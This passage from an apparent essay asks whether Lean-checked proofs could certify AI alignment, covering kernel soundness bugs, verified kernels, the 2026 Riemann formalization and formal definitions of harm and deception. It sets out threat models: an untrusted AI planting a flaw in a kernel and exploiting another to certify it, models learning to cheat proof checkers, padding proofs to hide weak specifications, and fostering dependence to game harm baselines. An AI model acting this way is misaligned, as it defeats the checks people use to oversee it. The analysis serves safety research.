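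Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept one in 100 invalid proofs, at random. If their errors are independent, both will accept about one in 10,000 invalid proofs. This is a reasonable estimate for honest mistakes, which are not aimed at either checker.

An attacker needs only one false proof that both checkers accept. Suppose each checker has a 50 percent chance of containing a bug that the attacker can find. If the bugs are independent and one proof can exploit both, the attacker succeeds with probability 25 percent. The second checker halves the risk from an attacker, whereas it divided the risk from honest mistakes by 100.

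Checkers can also share a flaw, because one team copied another's code or because two teams misunderstood the same rule. Lean4Lean had the Collatz bug because its treatment of these definitions was a translation of the official kernel's. Let *s* be the chance that all the checkers share an exploitable flaw. If they don't, let *p* be the chance that any one of them has an exploitable flaw of its own. With *k* checkers, an attacker who can combine any set of flaws succeeds with probability

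s + (1 − s)p^k

If *s* is 5 percent and *p* is 50 percent, this gives:

| Number of checkers | Chance that an attack can succeed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% |
| 2 | 28.8% |
| 5 | 8.0% |
| 10 | 5.1% |

However many checkers people add, the risk never falls below the 5 percent chance of a shared flaw.

The formula is too pessimistic in one way, because an attacker can't always combine bugs. The Collatz bug was unusually easy to combine with another because the official kernel ignored one part of the definition, so an attacker could fill that part with whatever would make the other checker wrongly accept the proof. By contrast, nanoda rejected both exploits of the bug that made the official kernel's result depend on the order of its queries.

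People can also make an attack harder by running checkers that the attacker did not know they would use. They can even write a new checker after the proof arrives, since the exported proof is only data. The project behind Lean now runs nanoda by default on its public comparator site and tracks new versions daily.

### Kernels with proofs of their own

The bugs in the official kernel were programming mistakes, so its developers set out to prove that a kernel had none. In October 2026 they released con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent. Claude worked under the "heavy supervision" of Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes fewer instructions than the official kernel.

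Here "consistent" means that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which is a set of mathematical objects that make all the theorems true together. No objects can make "false" true, so con-leche can never accept a proof of it, provided that the set theory is consistent. The consistency proof covers every possible input, including those an attacker designs.

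The theorem covers con-leche's code but not the compiler and runtime that turn it into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate the kernel into Rust, and used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows con-leche's checking algorithm. Lean's compiler and Rust's are unlikely to contain the same bug, so running both kernels protects against a fault in either compiler. Neither kernel accepted any of the Arena's invalid proofs, though each declined to process three of them.

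A consistent theory can still prove false theorems. Suppose someone adds to ordinary set theory the axiom that ordinary set theory is inconsistent. If ordinary set theory is in fact consistent, then the new theory is also consistent, by a result of Kurt Gödel, but it proves the false statement that ordinary set theory is inconsistent.

*Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) compares Lean's logic with ordinary set theory plus an assumption that there are infinitely many of certain extremely large infinite sets. It shows that the two systems prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. A mathematician who accepts this set theory should therefore also accept a Lean proof that there are infinitely many pairs of primes differing by two. Claims about what a program will do can be written as statements about whole numbers, so the result covers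 many of the theorems people would want about software. The result applies only to Lean's logic, and a program that implements the logic can still contain bugs.

### Whether this is circular

The official Lean kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent, although bugs in that kernel were a reason for building con-leche. The check therefore seems to be weak evidence, because an unsound kernel could accept a proof that any checker, including itself, is sound.

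Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. Gödel proved that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so any proof of its consistency has to assume something from outside the system. For con-leche, that assumption is the consistency of set theory, which most mathematicians already accept. Trusting the official kernel to check the proof is a separate assumption, which people can test.

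con-leche can be unsound despite its proof only if it contains an error and the official kernel accepted an invalid proof that it doesn't. If Claude wrote the proof in good faith, this combination is very unlikely and the circularity is close to harmless, because the proof would have to trigger a kernel bug by accident, which normally takes deliberate effort.

The risk is greater if the AI may be working against the people using it. Such an AI could hide a flaw in con-leche, exploit the official kernel so that it accepts a false proof of con-leche's consistency, and use the flaw later. The best protection is to run the consistency proof through checkers that other people wrote. The Arena already uses the con-leche project as one of its large test files, and nanoda and most other entries accept it. Con-leche accepts it too, but that is little extra evidence, since an unsound checker could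 also approve itself.

People still have to read the theorem about con-leche, including its definitions of "accepts" and "model". Lean's developers are designing simpler kernels partly to make this easier. Trust also depends on who wrote each part. If one AI supplied the checkers, the proofs that they are sound and the alignment solution, it would have had the chance to prepare an attack. It could not have planted a flaw in a checker that people finished before the AI existed, though it might find an accidental one.

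### Whether anyone would notice a false proof

Max and Thomas, who wrote *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, have bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-generated Lean proof would fool experts. Max wins if, within a year, somebody publishes such a proof that passes comparator, and experienced Lean programmers who discuss it need at least 48 hours to find the flaw. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong theorem statement.

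Max, who works in cybersecurity and formal methods, expects companies to train models against Lean until some learn to cheat well. Thomas, who writes and reviews programs that extend Lean, also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, but thinks experts will catch it quickly. They can load the exported proof into a fresh copy of Lean and examine it with many tools, and another tool will often flag an exploit that the kernel accepts. For example, when someone writes the bad definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before the kernel checks it.

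Thomas worries more about exploits hidden in very long proofs, since AI can produce 100 million lines of code. De Moura reports that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's last theorem has more than 13 million lines and that another project has more than 50 million. The current method of checking proofs with external kernels does not scale to projects of that size. An alignment proof could also be very long, and people might then have to rely on fewer checkers than for a short theorem.

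The Collatz disproof also invited suspicion because most mathematicians believe the conjecture. People would be hoping for a proof that an alignment solution works, so they might look less hard for a flaw in it.

Waiting can help, because an exported proof can be kept and checked again whenever someone repairs a kernel or writes a new one. The Collatz disproof passed the official kernel on 25 July and would have failed a few days later. Mathematicians could then withdraw a theorem, but people who had already released an AI because of such a proof might not be able to undo the release.

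## What the machine-checked mathematics of 2026 shows

In 2026 mathematicians accepted a famous conjecture because computers had checked a proof that no human could follow. The proposal is for people to accept an alignment solution in the same way. The mathematicians could accept the conjecture within a day because other people had already stated it exactly in Lean. They learned much less from a checked proof when nobody had written such a statement.

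### A proof nobody can explain

The zeta function, written ζ(s), takes complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The points where it equals zero determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It is zero at every negative even number, and mathematicians call these zeros trivial. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the other zeros have real part ½.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude: 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper. That is probably more Lean than humans have ever written (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The code has no comments, a prose version ran past 250,000 pages, and Alpöge admits to not having mastered large parts of the argument (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). Kevin Buzzard, a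 mathematician at Imperial College London who works on Lean, said "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*).

The next day Lean's developers and users certified the result in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

On the day Alpöge's proof appeared, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page human-written draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, which an expert had been reading for months. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, recounts that within hours readers using AI models had reported problems in Masullo's draft. Experts could settle whether Alpöge's proof was correct much sooner, even though it was far longer, because they did not have to read it.

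Some philosophers object to calling Alpöge's code a proof. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight. That is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but people can rely on the result without the insight, as they can with the Jacobian counterexample.

### The four questions

Eight days before the release, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any Lean code, especially code from an AI, in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The certifiers answered each of them:

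1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one? Alpöge's theorem uses Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had already examined.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated? It might have redefined a term along the way. The certifiers put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.
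4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel? Several kernels by different programmers accepted it, including two that come with soundness proofs of their own.

Computers can answer the last three questions quickly. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that the exported proof fills 62 gigabytes. The independent kernel nanoda checked it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche, one of the kernels with a soundness proof, did so in just over three minutes on 64.

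The hardware can still be a problem. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at an earlier proof of 13 million lines, his computer ran out of memory, so he compiled the code on a machine Anthropic lent him, with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. This was harmless for a theorem that nobody doubted, but people checking a company's proof that its AI is safe should not have to use the company's computer.

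### What a reader of the statement has to check

The first question needs a person. Written in ordinary symbols, Mathlib's definition is:

∀ s ∈ ℂ. (ζ(s) = 0 ∧ s ∉ {−2, −4, −6, …} ∧ s ≠ 1) ⇒ Re(s) = ½

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes one clause at a time from a statement of the Riemann hypothesis to see what changes. Without the clause that excludes the negative even numbers, the statement is no longer the Riemann hypothesis. It is false, and therefore can't be proved, because ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 is not ½.

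The clause s ≠ 1 makes no difference, but it is harder to judge. In mathematics ζ has no value at 1. In Lean every function has a value everywhere, and 1 divided by 0 is defined as 0, so Mathlib's ζ has a value of about −0.977 at 1 as a by-product of how David Loeffler and Michael Stoll constructed it. Loeffler's first version of the statement left the clause out, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the danger. If the value at 1 had been 0, 1 would have counted as a zero in the wrong place and that version would have been false. A number theorist who did not know Lean's convention about division could easily have missed this.

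Alpöge also proved the corresponding result for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of ζ that describe primes in evenly spaced sequences. Mathlib had no ready-made statement for these, so the release supplied its own. One version covers every s with 0 < Re(s) < 1. If the first "<" were "≤", the statement would be false. A simple example is the L-function

L(s) = (1 − 2^−s) ζ(s)

At s = 2πi/ln 2 the factor in brackets is zero, and the real part of this s is 0.

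Dropping the clause about negative even numbers, or allowing points with Re(s) = 0, makes the statement too strong, and the failure to find a proof would expose either mistake. A mistake that made the statement too weak would be worse. If the definition also limited s to imaginary parts between −100 and 100, an AI could prove the statement, because mathematicians settled that case by calculation long ago. Every kernel would rightly accept the proof, and only a reader would notice that the statement was not the Riemann hypothesis.

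The release's statements fit into about twenty lines because Mathlib defines the terms they use. When exported for checking, the statements and the material they depend on came to 51,692 definitions, theorems and other entries, compared with about 1.47 million for the whole proof. The same text can also change meaning when Mathlib changes. Five days later, Luke Sernau of Anthropic released a rewrite of about 76,000 lines that used a different version of Mathlib. The text of the statements was identical, but Sutherland found differences among the lower-level definitions and noted that nobody had formally checked that the two versions were equivalent.

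### Statements that are wrong, long or missing

Buzzard gives an example of how easily a short statement goes wrong. Fermat's last theorem concerns whole-number powers above the second, and this looks like a fair version of it:

∀ a, b, c, n ∈ ℕ. n ≥ 3 ⇒ aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

The statement is false because ℕ includes zero in Lean, so a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 is a counterexample. The two lines of Lean that express it still compile without errors. Requiring a, b and c to be nonzero fixes the statement.

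That one line was the only Lean that humans wrote when Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how a team of Claude agents produced 13 million lines in eleven days. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) puts the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, at around 20 years of human work. The agents stated and proved 29,511 theorems on the way to Fermat's. They usually checked that a statement was true before working on it, and caught several false ones early. No human had to read these statements, because a mistake in one could waste the agents' time but could not change what the final theorem meant.

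Some mathematical claims take a lot of work just to state formally. A recent Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, which did not yet define some of the concepts involved.

The classification of finite simple groups has a similar difficulty. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the simple groups are the ones that cannot be broken down into smaller ones. The theorem says that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages. In October 2026 the company Axiom released a 43.1-million-line Lean version that its AI agents had written in 24 days. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous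 Theorem* (2026), the work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record that the company had to resolve, so the machine check found problems that decades of human reading had missed.

To know what Axiom proved, however, a reader has to understand about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of most of the sporadic groups. The definitions are in a library called Tau Ceti. According to its entry in Lean's package index, AIs write and review the code while humans set the direction. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

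Sometimes the Lean code published with a paper does not state the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counts about 38 such omissions among the 290 theorems that came with code, so a reader who assumed that the code covers the main theorem would be wrong about one time in eight. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said otherwise, and Buzzard suspects that it published before some of the formalizations were finished.

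The same gap between paper and code appeared in December, when OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, the claim that a certain kind of four-dimensional space must be the ordinary sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample. One counterexample refutes the conjecture, but the papers also claim that there are infinitely many, which the Lean proof does not cover.

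A mismatch between the written proof and the Lean proof matters less. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the two differ for OpenAI's result about the equations of fluid flow, and warns that an AI may change the meaning of a text to get something Lean will accept. This is a serious objection to using Lean as evidence that a written argument is right, but the alignment proposal doesn't need the written argument. If people have the right statement in Lean, any valid proof of it will do. Accordingly, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues have little doubt in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that the fluid-flow result is correct, even though they find most of the written proof incomprehensible.

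### When a proof is evidence for its statement

Buzzard remarks that Axiom's proof is by far the strongest evidence that the Lean statement of the classification is right. This reasoning is sensible for this theorem because mathematicians already believed that the list of simple groups was complete. If the Lean definition of one sporadic group had described some other group by mistake, the real one would have been missing from the list. The statement "every finite simple group is on this list" would then have been false, and so impossible to prove.

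The test can catch a definition that is too narrow, but not one that is too loose. If a definition let in extra groups, every finite simple group would still be on the list and the theorem would still be provable. In the extreme case, one entry would cover every group and the proof would take one line. Mathematicians can guard against this by proving other facts they already know about the groups. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) does this for separate definitions of 15 sporadic groups, proving that each group is simple and has the right number of elements, which would be impossible for a definition that let in every group.

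A safety specification is more likely to be too weak than too strong, and proofs do not detect when a specification is too weak. It typically lists what an AI must not do, so any prohibition its writers forget makes it easier to satisfy. The sorting specification that accepted an empty list was easy to prove because it also left out a requirement. Contradictory assumptions make a specification easy to prove too, because anything follows from them.

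An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. In the example, an AI always proves a statement that is too weak and never proves one that is too strong.

| | Known theorem | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| Statement is right | 80% | 40% |
| Statement is too strong | 18% | 10% |
| Statement is too weak | 2% | 50% |
| Chance that the AI finds a proof if the statement is right | 100% | 50% |
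| Chance that the statement is right once the AI has proved it | 98% | 29% |

For the known theorem, the proof raises confidence in the statement from 80 to 98 percent. For the safety specification, it lowers confidence from 40 to 29 percent, because the AI is more likely to prove a specification that is too weak than a correct one. On these assumptions, a proof raises confidence in its statement only if the AI's chance of proving a correct statement is greater than the share of faulty statements that are too weak. Even if the AI could prove every correct specification, a proof would raise confidence in the safety specification only from 40 to 44 percent.

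People could treat a surprisingly easy proof as a sign that the specification may be too weak, but this check would be less useful for alignment than for mathematics. Mathematicians would have been suspicious of a one-page proof of the classification because they knew how hard the theorem was. Nobody knows how long a proof of alignment ought to be, so only an extremely short one would look suspicious, and an AI that wanted to hide a weak specification could pad its proof.

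### What mathematics had in advance

When Loeffler's draft left out s ≠ 1, two colleagues could identify the error because all of them already agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis means. Mathematicians also agree on what follows from it. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's theorem with earlier Lean work to obtain Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors that mathematicians already knew to be equivalent to the hypothesis. Deriving it therefore also served as a check on the formal statement. There is no comparable agreement about what scheming or harm is. People do agree on some clear cases, which can show that a definition is wrong but not that it is complete.

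Mathematicians also had Mathlib, a library begun in 2017 that Hales says has over 100,000 definitions, nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 700 contributors. Each proof of a familiar fact from a definition tests whether the definition behaves as it should. Someone trying to prove things about an AI could take probability and much else from such a library, but would find no definition of deception that hundreds of people had tested.

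AI could write definitions for alignment quickly, but somebody would need a reference to check them against. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents a library of 16 million lines in which every entry links to the passage it formalizes in a standard reference work on geometry. Readers can check the entries because that work, which took two decades, already existed. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of papers that AI has translated into Lean, also has sources to compare against, but it carries a warning that humans still need to verify whether the statements are faithful to them.

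Alignment work can easily copy one advantage of mathematics. Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, written by other people, before Alpöge had a proof. Anyone commissioning an alignment solution can likewise settle the specification before the AI starts work and keep the AI from editing it. This stops the AI from changing the specification to suit its solution, but it doesn't ensure that the specification is good.

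The remaining advantage is that the Riemann hypothesis is about numbers, so once its definition is right, nothing outside the mathematics might behave differently. A theorem about a training method can share this advantage, but a claim about what a deployed AI will do to people cannot. The difficulty appears even with puzzles and card tricks. *The Footprint Moved*, from the AI-written website Artificial Wasteland, applied Buzzard's questions to 26 of the site's own Lean files. Six kernels accepted all the files, but 13 statements on the site claimed more than the files proved. The review listed twenty further discrepancies. In most of these, a file proved something exact about its own definition, while the page discussed the real thing that the definition stood for.

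## Formal definitions of harm and deception

Researchers have defined harm and deception precisely enough to use the definitions in a theorem, but nobody has tested any such definition as thoroughly as mathematicians tested their definition of the Riemann hypothesis. Each definition leaves some choices to its user, such as what to compare an action with, and those choices often determine whether the action counts as harmful or deceptive.

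### Harm as a comparison with what would have happened

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Both have an 80 percent survival rate, but doctors would favour treatment 1 because treatment 2 kills some people who would have lived without it.

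To count those people, we need a structural causal model. It lists variables and gives a formula for computing each one from its direct causes and from background factors that nothing in the model affects. It also gives the probabilities of the background factors. To predict the effect of an action, we replace the action's formula with a fixed value. To work out what would have happened otherwise, we keep the background factors as they were and change only the action.

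Richens and colleagues use three independent background factors. Half of the patients are robust, meaning that they would survive the disease untreated. Treatment 1 does not work on 40 percent of patients, and 20 percent have a fatal allergy to treatment 2. After treatment 1, the patients who are neither robust nor responsive to it die. They make up 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent, of all patients, and they would also have died without treatment. After treatment 2, 20 percent of patients die as well, but the treatment itself kills them, and half of them (10 percent of all patients) were robust and would have lived without it.

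The harm of an action is how much worse off it leaves someone than a default action would have, or zero if it leaves them no worse off. If U_a is a person's well-being after action *a*, and U_d is their well-being after the default *d* with the same background factors, the expected harm is

E[max(0, U_d − U_a)]

With no treatment as the default and survival worth 1, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. Swapping U_d and U_a gives the expected benefit, which is 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 2. Benefit minus harm always equals the change in average well-being. That change is 0.3 for both treatments, so we can't distinguish them by average well-being.

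A safety specification could set a limit δ on expected harm in every causal model that people consider possible:

E_M[max(0, U_d − U_a)] ≤ δ for every M in 𝓜

A proof assistant could check a proof of this. Before asking for one, people would have to agree on a measure of well-being, a default, a limit and a set of models. They would also have to decide how to add up harms to different people, because a limit on total harm lets an AI concentrate all of that harm on one person. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) suggest adding a penalty whenever some group suffers much more than average, but somebody has to list the groups in advance.

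### What outcomes cannot reveal

Most AI systems learn from outcomes, such as whether patients survive. An action does needless harm if another action would do at least as well on average and cause less harm. Richens and colleagues prove that no objective based only on circumstances, actions and outcomes prevents needless harm in every environment. The proof assumes that people's well-being depends on outcomes and not just on the AI's action.

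Treatment 2 shows why. The 20 percent with the allergy could be any of these groups:

| Who has the fatal allergy | Survival with treatment 2 | Patients killed who would have lived |
|---|---|---|
| Only people whom the disease would have killed | 80% | 0% |
| Robust and other patients equally | 80% | 10% |
| Only robust patients | 80% | 20% |

A clinical trial would give the same results in all three cases. Suppose another treatment also saves 80 percent, but kills 5 percent who would have lived. Treatment 2 is less harmful than this other treatment in the first case and more harmful in the third. An objective that depends only on outcomes must rank the two treatments the same way in both cases, so it can lead to needless harm in one of them. Retraining the AI on new outcomes would not help. The theorem shows that such environments exist, but not how often an AI would encounter one.

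The same fact makes the definition hard to use in a proof. Nobody can observe one patient both with and without treatment, so no trial can show which row of the table is true. Richens and colleagues suggest assuming the greatest harm that fits the data, which is 20 percent for treatment 2. This assumption is safe, but trial data give the same upper limit of 20 percent for treatment 1, which harms nobody in their model. A proof that relied only on trial data therefore could not distinguish the two treatments, as the definition was meant to do. To do better, someone has to justify a causal model, and every guarantee about the world involves the difficulty of finding one.

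The proof's meaning also depends on whose model it uses. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies definitions of harm within an AI's own internal model. Under this approach, an AI that wrongly believed a drug was safe would do no expected harm by prescribing it.

Richens and colleagues propose that an AI should maximise well-being minus λ times harm, where λ expresses how strongly people want to avoid harm. They tested this on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a statistical model fitted to earlier clinical trials. They calculated that a dose lower than the one with the best average effect would reduce expected harm by 90 percent and the average effect by only 2 percent. The calculation assumes that a patient's random variation would be the same at every dose, which trials cannot test.

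The choice of λ can reverse a decision. Suppose treatment 2 is the only one available. It scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so an AI with λ above 3 would leave patients untreated, and half of them would die instead of a fifth. The drug calculation used values of 10 and 100. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) objects that when the outcome is death, decisions based on counterfactual harm will in general lead to more deaths. Someone who thinks that killing is worse than letting die may accept this. People have to settle this moral disagreement before they write the specification.

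### A definition that disagrees

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. For them, an action harms someone if:

1. The person ends up below the default level.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Beckers and colleagues use a test of causation that lets us hold some facts fixed while we change the action. In their example, a military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake when rebels were about to kill everyone there. The refugees would have died even if the drone had done nothing, so the bombing did zero harm under the basic definition of Richens and colleagues. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the rebels did not kill the refugees. The refugees would then have lived if the drone had not bombed them, so the bombing harmed them.

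An AI system could count as harmless under the basic definition while doing damage that something else was about to do. If many AI agents compete to exploit the same weakness in a bank's software, any one of them can steal the money and leave the bank no worse off than it would have been, because another agent would have stolen it. Richens and colleagues' extended definition handles such cases by counting only some of the routes by which an action affects a person, but someone has to choose which routes count.

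Richens and colleagues use the example of a drowning soldier to show that holding facts fixed can also give the wrong answer. An officer could swim out to save the soldier but does not. One enemy sharpshooter would shoot the soldier if the officer tried, and another shoots him because the officer does not try, so he dies either way. But if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded. The officer therefore harmed the soldier under the definition of Beckers and colleagues.

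The definitions also give different results for the two treatments. Beckers and colleagues compare all the options at once and take being cured as the default level. Treatment 2 would have saved four-fifths of the 20 percent of patients who die after treatment 1, so Beckers and colleagues count treatment 1 as harming 16 percent of all patients. Treatment 2 causes every death that follows it, because it kills before the disease can.

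| | Richens and colleagues | Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed by treatment 1 | 0% | 16% |
| Harmed by treatment 2 | 10% | 20% |

Both definitions rank treatment 1 as less harmful. But if a specification allowed harm to at most 5 percent of patients, treatment 1 would fail under the stricter definition and pass under the other. Richens and colleagues reply that a treatment that works less well than another is less beneficial, not harmful. People normally talk about medicines this way, which is a good reason not to use the stricter definition for them. For an AI that controls something they depend on, people might prefer the stricter definition.

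The stricter definition is also harder to compute. In the worst case, the time needed to decide whether an action did harm probably grows exponentially with the number of variables. Beckers and colleagues expect most causal models in practice to be small, but Richens and colleagues answer that the method does not fit even their drug model, which has a continuous range of doses.

### Choosing the default

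Beckers and colleagues say that a customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. The act and its effects are the same, and only the default against which harm is judged differs. They regard this flexibility as a strength of their definition because it shows exactly what people disagree about. It also means that a safety proof can rely on a wrong default without anyone noticing.

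Suppose a patient's health is 8 on a scale of 10 and would fall to 3 without treatment. An AI chooses a treatment that leaves it at 5, when the best available treatment would have left it at 7.

| What we compare the result with | Baseline | Verdict on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 3 | Patient is 2 points better off |
| The starting state | 8 | Patient is 3 points worse off |
| The best available action | 7 | Patient is 2 points worse off |

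People have proposed different baselines for judging whether an AI causes harm. *Owner-Harm* (2026) uses the starting state, so an AI agent harms its owner if its actions leave the owner worse off than before. Under this definition, an agent that slows a loss it could not prevent still counts as causing harm. The definition also doesn't cover harm to anyone else. In ARIA's plan for Safeguarded AI, Ammann instead suggests limiting "the probability of a harmful outcome relative to a do-nothing counterfactual".

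That phrase could have two meanings, which give different results. The limit could apply to how much the AI raises the probability of harm, in which case treatment 2 passes easily because it lowers the probability of death from 50 to 20 percent. It could instead apply to the probability of a death that would not have happened otherwise, which is 10 percent for treatment 2. The first version is easier to prove, because ordinary trials can measure the probability of death with and without the treatment, but it allows an AI to kill some people as long as it saves more.

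An AI that does nothing satisfies both versions. Beckers and colleagues object that, with this default, a doctor who refuses to treat patients does them no harm. An AI that notices a crack in a dam and tells no one would also satisfy both. The specification therefore needs a separate requirement that the AI help.

Doing nothing is harder to define for a system that is already in control. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. Its designers assume that the driver, Bob, needs 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into a fence and injures him slightly. If the car's only alternative was to do nothing and injure him badly, the manufacturer can argue that the car prevented something worse. Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he could have avoided both collisions. Adding this third option to the model changes the verdict on whether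 the car harmed him. An untrusted AI that helped to write the model could leave out the option that makes its behaviour look bad.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) considers an AI that only answers questions, for which doing nothing means withholding an answer. The designers must specify a harmful event *H*, and the system withholds any answer that would raise the probability of *H* too much. The paper says that this assumes withholding is the cautious choice, and that an AI that takes actions needs a different safe default.

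The default can also shift. Once a city relies on an AI to run its power grid, the AI doing nothing would cause a blackout, so almost anything it does looks harmless by comparison. An AI could therefore make the test easier to pass by making people depend on it. People could instead compare its actions with a world in which they had never deployed it, but that world becomes harder to model every year.

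A related problem arises when people compare each change with current practice. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, give an invented example with three ways of handling latent tuberculosis, an infection that causes no illness yet. They rank the six possible outcomes from worst (1) to best (6):

| Choice | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1); 5/6 still have latent infection (4) |
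| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop an infection that resists strong drugs (2); 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop an infection that resists weak drugs (3); 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones, but at least two-thirds do worse with weak antibiotics than with no treatment. An AI that changed a policy in steps could therefore pass a test requiring each step to help at least as many people as it harms, and still leave most people worse off than when it started. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average well-being, which can't produce a cycle like this, but that measure could not distinguish between the two treatments with 80 percent survival.

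The definition works best where the default is obvious and people can check the outcome. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) considers software that gives an expert a set of likely answers. The default is the expert deciding alone, and the software does harm when an expert who would have been right alone gets the answer wrong with its help. The user sets a limit on average harm, and the method finds settings that stay below it. Such software could still make an expert's mistakes worse, because the definition doesn't count cases the expert would have got wrong alone.

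People can also avoid choosing a default by listing unacceptable outcomes. A sample safety argument in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) defines unacceptable harm from a coding agent's products as a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. This is much easier to read than a causal formula, but somebody has to decide which deaths the products caused. The argument's rule is to attribute a case with several causes to the dominant one, but according to the paper, nobody has tested this rule on such cases. An agent whose products caused a $9 million loss and injured one person would also pass under this definition.

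### Deception as a pattern of behaviour

Francis Rhys Ward and others took a definition from philosophy, that to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one does not hold oneself, and expressed it with causal models of games. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it in three clauses. An agent *S* deceives an agent *T* about a statement φ if:

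1. *S* intentionally causes *T*'s decision.
2. *T* believes φ, and φ is false.
3. *S* does not believe φ.

The definitions of belief and intention refer to behaviour, so applying them does not require looking inside the AI. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false. An agent intends a result if it would have been willing to follow some other policy had that result been guaranteed anyway.

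Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. *S* is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only *S* knows which. *S* can defend or retreat. *T* sees which *S* chooses and decides whether to attack, which benefits *T* only if *S* is weak. *S* gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for retreating if weak or defending if strong.

A weak *S* that retreats provokes an attack and gets 1 point. If it defends, *T* takes it for strong and leaves it alone, and it gets 2. The best policy for *S* is therefore always to defend. When *S* is weak, this meets all three clauses:

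1. If *T* were certain not to attack, a weak *S* would retreat and get 3 points. It defends only to prevent the attack, so it intends *T*'s decision.
2. *T* holds back, as it would if it had seen that *S* was strong, and would have attacked if it had seen that *S* was weak. *T* therefore believes that *S* is strong, which is false.
3. *S* defends whether it is strong or weak. By the behavioural test it has no belief about its own strength, so it does not believe that it is strong.

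The last clause requires only that *S* lacks the belief, not that *S* knows the truth. An AI that says whatever achieves its goal, regardless of whether it is true, can therefore count as deceptive.

In the experiments, *S* learned to deceive when nothing prevented it. Sahbane and colleagues then tried two remedies. Training *S* as if it could not influence *T* produced an honest *S* in the war game. Shielding, in which they checked every improved policy for deception and kept it only if it passed, also worked.

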